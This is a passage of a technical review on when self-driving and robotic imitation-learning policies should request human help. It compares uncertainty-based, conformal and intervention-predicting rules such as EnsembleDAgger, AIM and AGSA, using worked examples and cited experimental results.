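| Sharp bend taken slowly, mid-lane | Yes | No | Depends on the commands compared |
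| Deliberate change into an empty lane | No | Yes | No |

In the slow drift, the expert needs to turn the wheel only slightly. In the sharp bend, the expert turns the wheel a long way, but a policy that has learned the bend well may need no help. Driving straight on there would be dangerous, but turning slightly too little would do almost no harm. In the lane change, the driver deliberately lets the margin shrink to zero, and turning back would also be safe.

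The loss of value therefore gives the right result for both the drift and the lane change. But a system has to estimate it, usually with another network that can also be wrong. The loss also depends on who drives next. A bad command in the middle of the lane does little harm if an expert then takes over, but may do much more if the same policy keeps driving and repeats it.

### How early a request has to come

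The last premise in the argument for uncertainty-triggered requests is that the estimate crosses its threshold early enough for someone to recover. Suppose the car is moving towards the line at a sideways speed w, and a correction accelerates it back towards the lane at a rate a. The car moves a further w²/(2a) towards the line before it stops moving outwards. To stay within the lane, the correction must therefore begin within

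longest delay = time to line crossing − w/(2a)

This delay has to cover the computation, the person's response and the time the steering takes to act. With a gentle correction of 1 metre per second squared, the car with the 1-degree heading error stays in its lane only if the delay is at most 1.7 seconds from the middle of the lane, or 0.24 seconds with 0.2 metres left. If the total delay were two seconds, the car would leave its lane even if the request came in the middle. At a slower sideways drift of 0.1 metres per second, 0.2 metres of margin still allows a delay of almost two seconds.

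Even an estimate that rises reliably as the margin shrinks can therefore trigger a request for help too late. Suppose the estimate depends only on the car's position and crosses the threshold 0.2 metres from the line. The request may be early enough for the slow drift, but probably not for the 1-degree error. A lower threshold would trigger the request earlier, but Mammar and colleagues put ordinary lane keeping at about 20 centimetres either side of the centre, which leaves 0.65 metres of margin. Requests triggered any further from the line would also occur in normal driving. With the 1-degree error, 0.65 metres allows a delay of about 1.3 seconds. An estimate that also responded to heading or speed could trigger the request earlier.

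Some measurements show earlier warnings. Michelmore and colleagues found significant changes in mutual information up to five seconds before simulated crashes, though they call these results preliminary. Grewal and colleagues' ensembles detected every failure one second before the car left the track, 97 to 99 per cent at two seconds, and 84 to 88 per cent at three. They cite earlier work in the same simulator suggesting that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour. By that standard, 12 to 16 per cent of the failures had no timely warning. The study did not test whether a person could have used the warnings to prevent the other failures.

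Other kinds of monitor have given shorter warnings on newer driving policies. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested four monitors, none of which used ensemble variance, on three policies in CARLA. Their own monitor learns to recognise warning signs in a policy's internal representations from recorded failures, including collisions, traffic-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the planned route. With alarms in at most 5 per cent of the frames that did not precede a failure, it warned an average of 0.70, 1.12 and 1.23 seconds ahead for the three policies. The three older monitors averaged between 0.34 and 1.16 seconds.

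These averages count a missed failure as zero and ignore any alarm more than two seconds before a failure. For the policy with the 0.70-second average, the monitor missed half the failures, so the warnings it did give came about 1.4 seconds ahead on average. When Liang and colleagues extended the limit to three seconds, the averages rose to between 0.98 and 1.71 seconds, so the two-second limit partly explains the lower averages.

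Liang and colleagues also plot the score before a collision with a roadside guardrail. It rises sharply only when the car is near the rail, but rises gradually in their examples of a red-light violation and a collision with another vehicle. The guardrail example may not be typical of road edges, because warnings were longer on average before collisions with fixed objects than before collisions with vehicles or pedestrians.

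An alarm rate of 5 per cent would mean about three seconds of alarms in every minute of safe driving, which few people would tolerate. *BATON* (2026) tested models that predict when drivers will take over from an automated system on real roads, and set a much stricter limit of one false alarm per hour. At that limit, the best model caught only 28 per cent of takeovers. Its median warning for those came three seconds ahead, the earliest the test allowed, so the main problem was missed takeovers rather than late warnings.

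## Whether calibration can make the threshold safe

Asking for help in time also depends on whether a threshold can separate safe states from unsafe ones, the third premise of the argument for asking when uncertain. An ensemble variance of 0.001 doesn't indicate how likely a failure is. Engineers can convert such a score into a probability of failure, or into a set of actions that very probably includes the right one. Both conversions can be accurate on average and still be wrong near the road edge.

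### Calibrated probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as forecast. In the example from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), it rains on 60 per cent of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of rain. Another calibrated forecaster might give one of those days only a 30 per cent chance, so calibration alone does not determine one correct probability.

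Many neural networks are badly calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a large image classifier was much more confident than its accuracy justified, and that adjusting a single number after training often fixed most of the problem. They measured it with the expected calibration error, which groups cases with similar forecasts into bins and compares each bin's average forecast with what happened:

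expected calibration error = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |average forecast − observed frequency|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 drives:

| Drives in the bin | Average forecast of failure | Observed failure rate | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2% | 1% | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 |
| 100 | 20% | 15% | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

Marvi and colleagues used drives on 1,000 training maps to fit a logistic curve that converts their self-play policy's dropout uncertainty into a probability of failure. They then tested the curve on the 113,000 drives described earlier. The expected calibration error was 0.014, which means the predicted probabilities differed from the observed failure rates by 1.4 percentage points on average.

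Calibration makes the uncertainty estimate easier to use. If missing a failed drive is 49 times as bad as reviewing a successful one unnecessarily, a reviewer should look at every drive with a failure probability above 2 per cent. Raw uncertainty scores don't provide such a direct way to choose a threshold.

The figure of 0.014 is weak evidence that uncertainty is informative, because only about 3.6 per cent of drives failed. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that a forecaster can get a very low calibration error by ignoring the evidence and always giving the average rate. In the invented example, forecasting 2.4 per cent for every drive would give an error of zero. Failure rates rose steadily from the least to the most uncertain drives, which is better evidence.

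The fitted curve rises with uncertainty, so it doesn't change how the drives rank. Any threshold on the failure probability therefore flags the same drives as some threshold on the original score. An engineer can use this kind of calibration to estimate how many failures will fall below the threshold, but it cannot catch more of them without also adding false requests.

Like the failure rates, the forecasts apply to whole drives, so they cannot show whether a warning would come at the dangerous moment. Even calibrated forecasts for single moments could be wrong near the edge. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 states a 1 per cent chance of failure, and 10 of them fail. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall, but if 5 of the failures are among the 20 states near the edge, the failure rate is 25 per cent there and about 0.5 per cent elsewhere. *Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the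 term "grouping loss" for the error that remains after calibration, and finds it in calibrated image and language models. Calibration can also get worse in new conditions, according to work reviewed in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible actions in place of a failure probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the standard version, which works as follows for a policy that outputs one steering number:

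1. Hold out some states from training and record the expert's action in each.
2. Give each held-out state a score, such as the distance between the policy's action and the expert's.
3. Sort the scores and choose a quantile q. For 95 per cent coverage with n held-out states, q is the score at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 states, it is the 950th smallest.
4. In a new state, form the set of all actions within q of the policy's action.

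A request rule adds one more step, which is to call the expert if the set is too wide.

The set contains the expert's action with a probability of at least 95 per cent, because the new state's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking with the held-out scores and so has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950. This is true whatever the policy's quality or the shape of its errors. A bad policy has larger scores and therefore wider sets. But the new state must come from the same source as the held-out states, or at least be exchangeable with them, meaning that the order in which the states arrive does not affect their probabilities.

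In this simple version, the set is equally wide everywhere, so the system would request help always or never. One remedy is to divide each score by the ensemble's standard deviation, √V. The set then extends q√V to either side of the average action. In state A, where the networks steer about 0.10 and the expert would steer −0.30, √V is about 0.0063. If q is 3, the set runs from about 0.08 to 0.12 and misses the expert's action. With the same q, requesting help when the set is wider than 0.19 is equivalent to requesting it when V exceeds about 0.001, which is the original variance rule. State A is one of the misses that a 95 per cent guarantee allows.

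The method can do better with a more informative score. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, tested it on a robot arm that puts a cup in a bin or a block in a hole. One model predicts the outcome of each of ten sampled movements, and a second compares descriptions of these outcomes with the user's instruction. The options for the conformal set are these outcomes and "none of the above". If the set contains only one outcome, the robot carries out the corresponding movement. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over.

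In the two tasks with a real robot arm, people intervened in 5 to 6 per cent of steps, compared with 16 and 26 per cent for EnsembleDAgger. Much of this reduction may come from predicting the outcomes rather than from calibration.

In Yuan and colleagues' tasks, decisions also depended on earlier ones, which violates the exchangeability assumption. They therefore treated each whole task as one data point and used its worst score. Their tasks had only two or three decisions, but a drive has thousands. Scoring each drive by its worst moment would probably make the sets too wide to be useful.

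*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses conformal prediction to set a threshold on novelty, measured as the distance to nearby states that the expert has already labelled. On simulated robots, the method needed up to 96 per cent fewer expert labels than DAgger. But the paper calls its guarantee "an idealized reference", because states along a drive are correlated and the policy changes during training. Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee would limit how often the system asks for labels, not how often the policy makes an unnoticed error.

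ConformalDAgger, from Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, does not need exchangeable states. It adjusts q during use. When the expert acts at every step, the rule is

new q = q + γ × (miss − α)

Here γ is a step size, α is the miss rate the designer will accept, and "miss" is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. If α is 0.1, a miss raises q by 0.9γ and a hit lowers it by 0.1γ, so q settles where about one set in ten misses. When the expert acts only occasionally, the method makes larger adjustments to compensate. In tests with a robot arm, the sets widened and the robot asked for more help after the expert began doing the task differently.

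The guarantee covers only the long-run average, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. The width of the set also depends on past errors, regardless of the current state, so a car that has driven well in the middle of the lane for several minutes could reach the edge with a narrow set.

### When the average hides the edge

Suppose that 2 per cent of states lie near the edge and none of their sets contains the right action. Overall coverage is still 95 per cent if 96.9 per cent of the sets in the other states contain the right action, because 0.98 × 0.969 is about 0.95. In 1,000 states, the right action would be missing from 20 sets near the edge and 30 elsewhere.

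Barber and colleagues give a similar example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients overall but for none under the age of 25. Real data can come close to this. Rafe and Das (2026), in *CHOIR*, predicted how badly drivers were injured in 4.04 million crashes in Texas. With one model, the prediction sets contained the recorded severity for 90 per cent of drivers overall, but for only 37.4 per cent of those not wearing a seat belt or other restraint. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) similarly reports that excess coverage of easy cases offset poor coverage of hard ones in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease.

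If the policy encounters edge states more often than they appear in the held-out data, even the average guarantee fails. In the example, if the share of edge states rises from 2 to 10 per cent, overall coverage falls to about 87 per cent. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) corrects for such changes in the mix of groups, but restoring average coverage would not ensure adequate coverage at the edge.

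A more direct fix is to calibrate edge states separately, with their own held-out data and q. When Rafe and Das did this for four groups of drivers, coverage was 89.8 to 90.7 per cent in every group for all seven models they tested. However, for motorcyclists and unrestrained drivers, the prediction sets included an average of 3.6 to 4.6 of the five possible severities, so they were almost uninformative.

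At the road edge, very wide sets would at least trigger requests for help. To include the expert's action in state A, q would have to be about 63 instead of 3. With the same limit on width, the system would then request help near the edge whenever V exceeded about 0.000002, which would be almost always. So if the ensemble is often confidently wrong there, separate calibration may be safer, but requests would depend mostly on the car's position rather than on the ensemble's uncertainty.

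The repair also requires the system to recognise edge states. This is easy in MetaDrive, but on a snowy road a camera system might mistake an edge state for an ordinary one and use the narrower set. Engineers may also want guarantees for overlapping groups, such as edge states and states on bends. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) provides a method for a finite list of such groups.

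Calibration also requires enough labelled edge states. With fewer than 19, 95 per cent coverage requires a position beyond the end of the sorted list, so the set has to include every possible action. For 99.9 per cent coverage, the minimum is 999. If 2 per cent of held-out states lie near the edge, collecting 999 takes about 50,000 states with known expert actions, and more in practice because successive moments of a drive are nearly identical. These are minimums, and reducing the coverage error takes more labels. According to *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), the error in a group shrinks with the square root of the number of its samples, so halving the error takes four times as many labels.

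### Guarantees for every state

Calibrating separately on edge states still gives only average coverage across those states. Coverage could be good for slow drifts on straight roads and poor on bends. Ideally, it would be 95 per cent in every state.

Barber and colleagues explain why it is impossible to guarantee coverage in every state without assumptions about the data. When observations are continuous, the exact same state almost never occurs twice, so however much data engineers collect, the right action could be completely different in a state they have not sampled. A method that guaranteed coverage anyway would need prediction sets of infinite average length.

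Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker goal, coverage in every group above a certain size, without naming the groups in advance. Aiming for 99.9 per cent coverage overall is enough to ensure 95 per cent coverage in any group that makes up at least 2 per cent of states. The misses then make up at most 0.1 per cent of all states, so even if they all fell in one 2 per cent group, they would be only 5 per cent of it. This method would protect the edge without needing to identify which states are near it, but the prediction sets would be much wider everywhere. Barber and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, essentially no method can do better.

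These results do not rule out useful guarantees when engineers know something about the problem. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews methods that accept a weaker guarantee or make additional assumptions. For steering, a natural assumption is that similar states need similar actions. This is reasonable in the middle of a lane but less so near the edge, where the right action can change sharply over a short distance.

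### Very rare failures

Even a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding a safety violation is far from what driving requires. Cheng and colleagues calculate that a car with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation in every ten seconds would have one about every three hours. They put the equivalent figure for human drivers below 1 in 10 million and argue that automated systems need to reach 1 in 100 million. The studies of safe navigation they reviewed covered probabilities no smaller than 1 in 1,000.

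Conformal prediction doesn't rely on the assumption of a normal distribution, which failed on their motorway data, but it still needs examples. By the same arithmetic as before, guaranteeing at most 1 miss in 100 million requires about 100 million held-out states. Cheng and colleagues found a similar relationship when they estimated bounds on drivers' movements directly from recordings. The smallest probability they could estimate accurately fell in proportion as the amount of data grew. If this trend continued, they would need trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, people in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

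A defender of request rules can reply that the rule does not have to be this reliable by itself. Suppose the policy needs help in 1 of every 1,000 ten-second periods, and 1 in 10 missed requests leads to harm. The rule could then miss 1 in 10,000 of the requests it should make and still keep harm to 1 in 100 million periods. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 situations in which the policy needed help, with no missed requests. Collecting them would take roughly 7.5 million kilometres of driving at 90 kilometres per hour. A large test fleet could drive that far, but it might have to start again whenever engineers retrained the policy.

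Grewal and colleagues' best ensembles missed 12 per cent of failures three seconds ahead, more than a thousand times the rate this example allows. Cheng and colleagues accept that combining several modules can make a system safer than any one of them, but only if the modules fail independently. An ensemble that supplies both the steering command and the warning does not meet this condition, because both come from the same networks.

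## Predicting when a person would step in

Several methods generate the warning with a model separate from the networks that steer the car. They train this model on the expert's actions to predict whether the expert would object to what the policy is about to do. Its score can be high even when all the networks in an ensemble agree, because it learns how the policy differs from the expert.

### SafeDAgger and FIRE

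Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built an early version for TORCS, a car racing simulator. Their method, SafeDAgger, trains one network to drive from a camera image and a second to judge from the same image whether the first can be trusted. The training label for the second network is

label = 0 if (policy's steering − expert's steering)² > τ, and 1 otherwise

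where τ is a fixed limit. Computing the label takes the expert's action, but using the trained classifier does not. When the classifier returns 0, the expert drives, and the computer adds that state and the expert's action to the training data. Both networks then train again. According to Zhang and Cho, SafeDAgger needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger and completed more laps without a crash.

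They expect the classifier to succeed where the policy fails because it has the easier task. It might only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one, while the policy has to work out how to steer. This is plausible for traffic but less so for the road edge. If the policy steers wrongly because it can't make out the edge in the image, a second network given the same image may not make it out either.

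The classifier also determines which new states the expert labels. If it wrongly classifies a state as safe, that state never enters the training data, so any correction has to come from similar states it flagged.

Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, raise two other objections to SafeDAgger. The method needs an expert who can label any state on demand, which is hard for a person. It also does not account for epistemic uncertainty, so its single limit may be too permissive in states where the policy has little training data.

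Ablett and colleagues built a failure predictor, FIRE, that learns to distinguish the expert's combinations of state and action from the policy's. It gives each combination a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those that resemble the expert's. If the score stays below 0.5 for k steps in a row, the robot stops and prompts the person to say whether it was about to fail. A false alarm raises k by 1. If the person has to stop the robot unprompted, k falls by 3, because the researchers consider a missed failure worse than a false alarm.

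They tested FIRE on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes or picks up objects. On 200 attempts per task, they compared its predictions with the doubt score of an ensemble of ten networks. FIRE did better in some cases and the ensemble in others. A rule that warned whenever either did was usually the best or close to it, which suggests that the two scores miss different failures. An engineer who adds a model of the expert's objections so has some reason to keep the ensemble too.

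FIRE can stop the arm to ask a question because the arm moves slowly, and Ablett and colleagues restrict the method to tasks of this kind. They estimate that k must be at least 30 to 50 steps, depending on the task, for most predictions to be right. At ten steps a second, that is a wait of three to five seconds. The car in the previous examples, which has a 1-degree heading error, would cross the line before then, because it takes only 1.9 seconds to get there from the middle of its lane.

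### How AIM scores an action

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), from Cai and colleagues, scores each action the policy proposes using a network called a proxy Q-function, written Q(s, a) for state s and action a. AIM uses no reward. Its network estimates how likely the expert is to intervene, whereas an ordinary Q-function estimates the total reward that follows an action.

Training begins with two drives in which the expert watches and takes over as needed. The computer stores the states in which the expert drove, along with the expert's actions, and keeps the states in which the policy drove separately. For each state in which the expert drove, it then sets up to two labels:

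- The expert's action a* gets −1.
- The current policy's action aₚ gets +1 if its squared difference from the expert's action exceeds a limit ε.

If the difference is smaller than ε, the policy's action gets no label of its own. The first part of the training loss makes the network's scores match these labels:

label loss = average of (Q(s, a*) + 1)² + average of f × (Q(s, aₚ) − 1)²

Here f is 1 if the squared difference exceeds ε and 0 otherwise. These terms cover only the states in which the expert drove. To reach the others, AIM adds a second loss that links each state to the next one, s′:

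temporal-difference loss = average of (Q(s, a) − γ × max Q′(s′, a′))²

The maximum is the highest score of any action a′ in the next state, and γ is 0.99. Q′ is a copy of the network that changes more slowly, which keeps the target steady. This average covers both the expert's driving and the policy's.

Suppose the car drifts outwards and reaches a state where the highest score is 1. If the network fits its targets exactly and no labels interfere, the state one step earlier scores 0.99 and the one before that about 0.98. At ten steps a second, the score two seconds earlier is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. AIM could therefore ask for help before the policy reaches the state in which the expert objected. Ensemble variance does not link the scores of successive states in this way.

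The formula's maximum includes actions that the policy no longer takes, which could cause false requests for help. If an old mistake keeps its high score, the states leading up to it may also keep high scores after the policy has improved.

The policy requests help when the score of its proposed action exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the computer scores the current policy's actions in states where the policy drove and picks the value that only 5 per cent of those scores exceed. It recalculates the threshold during training. Once the expert is driving, control returns to the policy when the squared difference between their actions is at most ε. Cai and colleagues set ε to the average squared difference in the states where the expert drove.

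### Five agreeing networks

In state A, five networks steer about 0.10 and the expert would steer −0.30. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the expert has driven in this state. The squared difference of 0.16 exceeds ε, so the policy's 0.10 is labeled +1 and the expert's −0.30 is labeled −1. After enough training, the policy's 0.10 should get a score near 1 in this state. With a threshold of 0.6, AIM would then ask for help, without using the ensemble variance of 0.00004.

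In state B, the networks' outputs vary widely, but their average is 0.10, which matches the expert's steering. The only label for 0.10 is −1, so AIM should not ask for help. AIM therefore makes the opposite decision from the variance rule in both states, and is correct in both.

The score can also respond quickly when the policy improves. If the policy later learns to steer −0.28 in state A, the score should fall as soon as the policy proposes that action, even before the proxy Q-function trains again. This is because −0.28 is close to the expert's −0.30, which has the label −1.

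All this assumes that the expert has driven in state A or in states very like it.

### Results in MetaDrive and MiniGrid

The expert in Cai and colleagues' tests of AIM was a program they had trained for 20 million steps. The policies learned on 50 MetaDrive maps and were tested on 50 others. Each method could involve the expert in at most 2,000 steps. The researchers trained every method five times with different random seeds and ran 50 test drives per policy without the expert. All the policies learned from the expert's actions in the same way, so the comparison mainly tests the rule for requesting help.

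| Method | Success rate | Share of route completed | Expert's share of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.91 | 24% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.60 ± 0.09 | 0.54 | 55% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 ± 0.03 | 0.73 | 21% |
| Expert program | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.93 | – |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the five training runs. AIM nearly matched the expert, and its lead over the ensemble methods was large compared with the variation between runs.

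The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is more informative. Cai and colleagues set ThriftyDAgger's novelty threshold to flag 5 per cent of states, the same share as AIM's, and its separate risk threshold to flag 1 per cent. The expert also did a similar share of the driving under both methods. AIM didn't ask for much more help, so its advantage probably comes from asking in more useful states.

These figures come from the best version of each policy during training, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use. EnsembleDAgger's success rate of 0.60 and average route completion of 0.54 cannot both describe the same drives, because a successful drive completes its whole route, so the average would be at least 0.60. The success rates also do not separate road departures from collisions.

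When Cai and colleagues removed the temporal-difference loss, AIM's success rate fell to 0.57, about the same as the two ensemble methods. In another variant, they used the +1 and −1 as rewards instead of direct targets for the score, and the success rate was 0.61. So labels for disagreement with the expert worked no better than ensemble variance unless AIM could pass them back to earlier states. Timing is therefore a likely reason for AIM's success, though the study did not measure how early AIM requested help.

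AIM also did well in MiniGrid, where a simulated agent has to open doors and cross rooms to reach a goal. The agent sees only a 7 by 7 grid of squares around it. It chooses among four actions, so any action that differs from the expert's counts as a disagreement. AIM succeeded in 63 per cent of tests after about 400 expert steps. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 42 per cent and EnsembleDAgger in 38 per cent, each with about 2,000 expert steps. The expert program succeeded in 78 per cent.

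A simpler MetaDrive road, with a bend at each end and a straight stretch between them, shows where each method asked for help. The straight had traffic cones and one roadblock, and there were no other vehicles. After 2,000 training steps, AIM asked for help only near the cones and the roadblock. After 3,000 it no longer asked at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it did not ask at all. ThriftyDAgger asked almost continuously along the straight during the first 2,000 steps and was still asking near the obstacles after 4,000.

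Cai and colleagues take AIM's pattern of requests after 2,000 steps as confirmation that the policy had learned to handle bends and stay on the road. But AIM would also make no request if it missed a dangerous drift. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the policy's actions with the expert's at the places where AIM made no request.

### States in which the expert has not driven

After the first two drives, AIM determines when the expert takes over, and therefore where new labels are collected. If the policy is wrong in an unfamiliar state near the edge and the score stays low, the expert does not drive there, so no label corrects the score and the same mistake can happen again. SafeDAgger's classifier has this problem too.

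Cai and colleagues reply that temporal-difference learning extends the scores to states where nobody has intervened. This works if the policy's drives lead into states that the expert has already corrected, but not if a drive ends off the road without an intervention. Neither part of the loss records a road departure, so the policy could leave the road several times without producing a +1 label.

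Cai and colleagues also argue that AIM stays responsive in frequently visited states because the policy's action keeps getting the label +1 as long as it differs from the expert's. This argument is sound for states stored from the expert's driving, which keep producing labels however often the policy visits them, but it does not apply to states that only the policy has visited.

A person watching the car provides information even without intervening. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that most methods ignore the moments without an intervention, and they model how interventions come about to learn from those moments too. If an attentive person lets the car continue at half a metre from the edge, the policy's action there was probably acceptable. In robot-gated learning, the person may be doing something else, in which case the lack of an intervention is not evidence about the policy's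 action. AIM could collect this information only in its first two drives.

A practical remedy would be to deliberately cover the road edge in the first drives. The expert could let the policy start close to the boundary at several speeds and headings, then take over. This would provide labels for the states that matter here, but it would require more work at the start.

### A fixed share of stored states

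Cai and colleagues criticise some earlier methods because a designer has to specify the rate of intervention by hand. AIM has a similar setting, the 5 per cent that determines its threshold. Cai and colleagues chose this value to balance safety during training against how much of the expert's time it would take.

AIM's threshold always flags about 5% of the stored states, or about 50 out of 1,000, regardless of how many are dangerous. ThriftyDAgger's budget for requests does not depend on the number of dangerous states either.

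Cai and colleagues expect requests to become rarer because the scores fall as the policy approaches the expert, but the threshold falls with the scores. If every stored state's score drops by 0.5, so does the threshold, and the same 50 states remain above it.

Requests can still die out, as they did on the road with the cones. The stored states include some that earlier, worse versions of the policy reached. If these have the highest scores and the improved policy no longer reaches them, few states on a new drive will exceed the threshold. The expert's share of the driving can also be well above 5 per cent, as it was in MetaDrive, because each request lasts until the expert and the policy agree.

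Engineers could freeze the threshold after training. The number of requests for help could then rise on difficult roads and fall on easy ones, as a safety system requires. The frozen threshold would still depend on the mix of states in the training drives, so engineers would have to check how many dangerous states fall below it.

### When the expert is a person

In AIM's tests, the expert was a program that intervened by the same rule that produces AIM's labels. A person would not follow that rule so exactly. Cai and colleagues used programs because trials with people take a long time and vary widely, and they acknowledge that the study assumes an expert who always acts correctly.

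Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, doubt that imitating people's interventions is a good way to decide when to ask for help. They plot the probability of asking under two rules during one drive in MetaDrive. A rule based on uncertainty gave a low probability when the car was pointing in a dangerous direction. A rule trained to imitate human interventions gave a high probability at that moment, but also later, when the car was safe. The researchers suspect that people had been overcautious near hazards, so the rule learned to be overcautious too.

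This example is only one drive, which Xue and colleagues use to motivate their own method. But the car points the wrong way while its uncertainty is low, which is closer to the road-edge problem than the turning car in AIM's comparison of variance with interventions.

Xue and colleagues' method, AGSA, asks for help and has the person judge afterwards whether the request was justified. The person also says whether the latest intervention went better than the one before. A network uses both answers to learn when to ask. The researchers argue that people can judge a past request more reliably than they can react in real time, especially when they are tired or the controls lag.

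The test used students who had little or no experience of MetaDrive, and added random delays to the controls. During 20,000 training steps, AGSA involved the person in about 40 per cent of steps, and its policy reached the destination in 40 per cent of test drives. The rule that imitated interventions involved the person in 47 per cent of steps and the uncertainty rule in 87 per cent, but neither resulting policy completed any test drives. The policies from two human-gated methods reached the destination in 17 and 19 per cent of test drives.

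These failures do not show that predicting interventions is useless, because the policies also learned in different ways. AGSA's policy learned to avoid actions that led to a request, while the other two copied the participants' imperfect driving. Xue and colleagues separated these effects on three simulated walking and running robots, with programs as experts, by changing only the request rule. On a scale where about 100 is expert performance, the average scores were:

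| Robot | Imitating interventions | Ensemble uncertainty | AGSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90 | 81 | 94 |
| HalfCheetah | 77 | 22 | 87 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 18 | 118 |

Imitating an expert's interventions worked better than using variance to measure uncertainty on two of the robots, but both methods failed on the third, so the benefit depends on the task. In AGSA, as in AIM, the person judges only the requests the system makes, so the system gets no direct feedback when it fails to ask for help it needs.

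### Harmless and dangerous differences

AIM's labels depend on how far the policy's action is from the expert's, whatever would follow from the difference. With ε at 0.05, two invented situations show what can go wrong:

| Situation | Policy's steering | Expert's steering | Squared difference | Label for the policy's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a wide, empty road | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.0625 | +1 |
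| Slow drift, 0.2 m from a kerb | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.0225 | None |

On the empty road, the label is +1 even though steering this way for a moment does no harm. Near the kerb, the car needs a small correction that the policy isn't making, but the difference is too small for a +1 label. This is the kind of error to expect from a policy that copies its previous command.

The rule for returning control has the same weakness. If the expert is driving 0.2 metres from the kerb and the two actions differ by this much, the squared difference is below ε, so the policy regains control and continues to drift.

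Temporal-difference learning may help. If the expert once had to turn sharply after such a drift, the policy's failure to turn gets a score of +1 at that point, and the loss passes this score back to the earlier, gentler part of the drift. This again depends on the expert having driven close to the edge.

Cai and colleagues defend the rule by citing earlier work in which a policy can match the expert, with a performance guarantee, if the limit on their difference is small enough. But AIM's limit, ε, is an average, and nothing ensures that it is small. It grows as the policy gets worse in the expert's states, so the rule allows more disagreement. A limit that tightened as the safety margin shrank would treat the two cases differently, but AIM's labels don't use the margin.

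### Correcting states the car has not reached

Teaching a policy to steer back from the edge normally means letting it get close to the edge. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reduces the need for this by applying each correction to states the car would have reached without the correction.

Before the policy acts, a simple model predicts where the car would go if it kept the same action for ten steps, or one second. The screen shows this path to the person, who takes over if it leads to a collision or off the road. The training method then assumes that the person's action would also have been better than the policy's in the first four predicted states. If the car is 0.5 metres from the edge and moving towards it at 0.44 metres per second, the fourth predicted state is about 0.32 metres away, and the policy learns about that position without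 the car going there.

For each predicted state s, with a* as the person's action and aₚ as the policy's, the training loss is

−log σ(c × [log π(a* | s) − log π(aₚ | s)])

Here π(a | s) measures how likely the policy is to choose action a, c is 0.1, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the person's action becomes more likely compared with the policy's. A second loss trains the policy to copy the person's actions in the states where the person actually drove.

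The method treats the person's action in the predicted states as better than the policy's, but not as exactly right. This distinction mattered in tests with an expert program, where the full method had a success rate of 0.81. Leaving the predicted states out reduced the rate to 0.42, and copying the expert's action in them reduced it to 0.36.

Applying a person's correction to more predicted states teaches the policy more about the dangerous ones, but if it is applied too far ahead, the correction no longer suits the later states. Success rose as the number of states increased from two to four and eventually fell as it increased further. Near the road edge, the right correction can change over a short distance, so the best number there may be smaller, though the study did not test this separately.

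With people providing the corrections in MetaDrive, the policy succeeded in 76 per cent of test drives after 10,000 training steps, of which people drove about 2,900. The training run took 12 minutes. ThriftyDAgger reached 45 per cent with 3,200 steps of human driving, and EnsembleDAgger reached 36 per cent with 3,800. The prediction does not have to be very good. With the expert program, a basic model of the car's motion that treated other vehicles as stationary scored 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the simulator's own predictions.

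Predictive Preference Learning leaves fewer mistakes for a request rule to catch later, but it doesn't decide when to ask for help, and the person has to watch throughout training. The same idea could supply AIM with +1 labels in predicted states near the edge, where the expert has not driven, but neither study tried this.

### Predicting whether help will be useful

A system can also learn from what happened after earlier requests for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) did this for a four-legged robot that explores unfamiliar ground while a person supervises it remotely. The person can help by marking a point on the map for the robot to walk to.

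Their request policy learned from 134 recorded missions in a simulator. At each moment it chooses between continuing alone and asking for help, and it is rewarded for exploring new ground and for requests that lead to progress. It also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how useful an intervention would be. In use, the policy asked mostly when predicted progress alone was low, and among those cases it asked more often when the predicted usefulness of an intervention was high.

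This separates two questions that AIM's score combines. A policy may differ from the expert and still make good progress, or it may be stuck in a place where the person can't help either. To check that help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

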